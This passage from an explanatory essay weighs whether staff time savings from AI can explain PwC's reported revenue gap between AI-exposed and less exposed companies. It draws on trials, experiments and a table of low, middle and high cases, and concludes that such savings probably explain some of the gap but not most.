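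Checking work can become a bottleneck. If programmers write 26% more code but their colleagues can review only 10% more, the company can release only 10% more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by approved code changes per engineer, so every gain depended on how quickly people could review code.

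Companies may also have to pass the savings on to customers. A law firm that charges $400 an hour earns $4,000 for ten hours of contract review. If AI cuts the work to seven hours, the firm earns $2,800, and its revenue per employee falls unless its lawyers find other paid work for the remaining three hours. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of AI's benefits in some of the most exposed professions.

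A company that can't sell more can still turn a 4.5% time saving into 4.7% more revenue per employee by not replacing people who leave.

### Why revenue may rise by more

AI can also increase sales without saving anyone time. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran randomised experiments with millions of users and products at an international online retailer. The effect on sales ranged from no detectable change to a 16.3% increase, depending on how the retailer used AI. The four uses that raised sales were together worth about $5 a year per consumer. Some of that money may have come from competitors, which would make the gain for retail as a whole smaller.

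Redesigning work may bring larger gains than speeding up existing tasks. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. All of them received AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, and these startups later earned more revenue than the rest. Since every startup had AI, the experiment measured the value of knowing how to reorganise work around it. A large insurer with established procedures would probably find it harder to reorganise than a startup.

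However, access to AI doesn't reliably raise revenue. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports on a trial in Kenya that gave randomly chosen small-business owners an adviser based on GPT-4. The trial measured revenue and profit directly, and the results don't rule out that the adviser had no effect.

### Whether AI could explain PwC's gap

The relative rise PwC found depends on how much more the most exposed companies gained from AI than the least exposed did. If AI had raised output by 4.7% in both groups, the gap between them wouldn't have changed.

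The table below shows three possible cases, assuming that revenue rises in line with output. The share of work done with AI is an average that includes companies where nobody uses it. The low case uses the earlier assumption that 55% of the most exposed companies and 15% of the least exposed use AI. If those companies use it for 45% of their suitable work, the group averages are about 25% and 7%.

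| Case | Most exposed: suitable time × share done with AI × time saved | Gain | Least exposed: suitable time × share done with AI × time saved | Gain | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% × 25% × 15% | 1.1% | 10% × 7% × 15% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| First example | 30% × 50% × 30% | 4.7% | 10% × 20% × 30% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| High | 50% × 60% × 30% | 9.9% | 10% × 20% × 30% | 0.6% | 9.2% |

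PwC's 5% falls within this range, so AI could plausibly account for all of it. If the least exposed companies gained 0.6%, the most exposed would have had to save about 5.3% of their working time. That would happen if half of their work suited AI, they used it for half of those tasks, and it cut the time the tasks took by 21%, as in the Copilot trials with programmers. Some software companies may have reached that level by 2025, but it is a lot to expect of the average company in a group that also includes insurers and architects.

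The low case is closer to the trial and survey results for most of the period, though it may understate AI use at the very large companies that dominate PwC's totals. It also fits better with the study of European firms, which produced an estimate that would explain about a third of the rise. Time saved by staff therefore probably explains some of PwC's gap, but not most of it. Sales of AI products could explain more of the gap, but the calculation leaves them out.

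The calculation can produce anything from 1% to 9%, so it would have seemed to fit a gap of 2% or 8% just as well. It shows that AI could have had an effect of the right size, but not that it did. The trials prove only that AI changed the work of particular people using particular tools.
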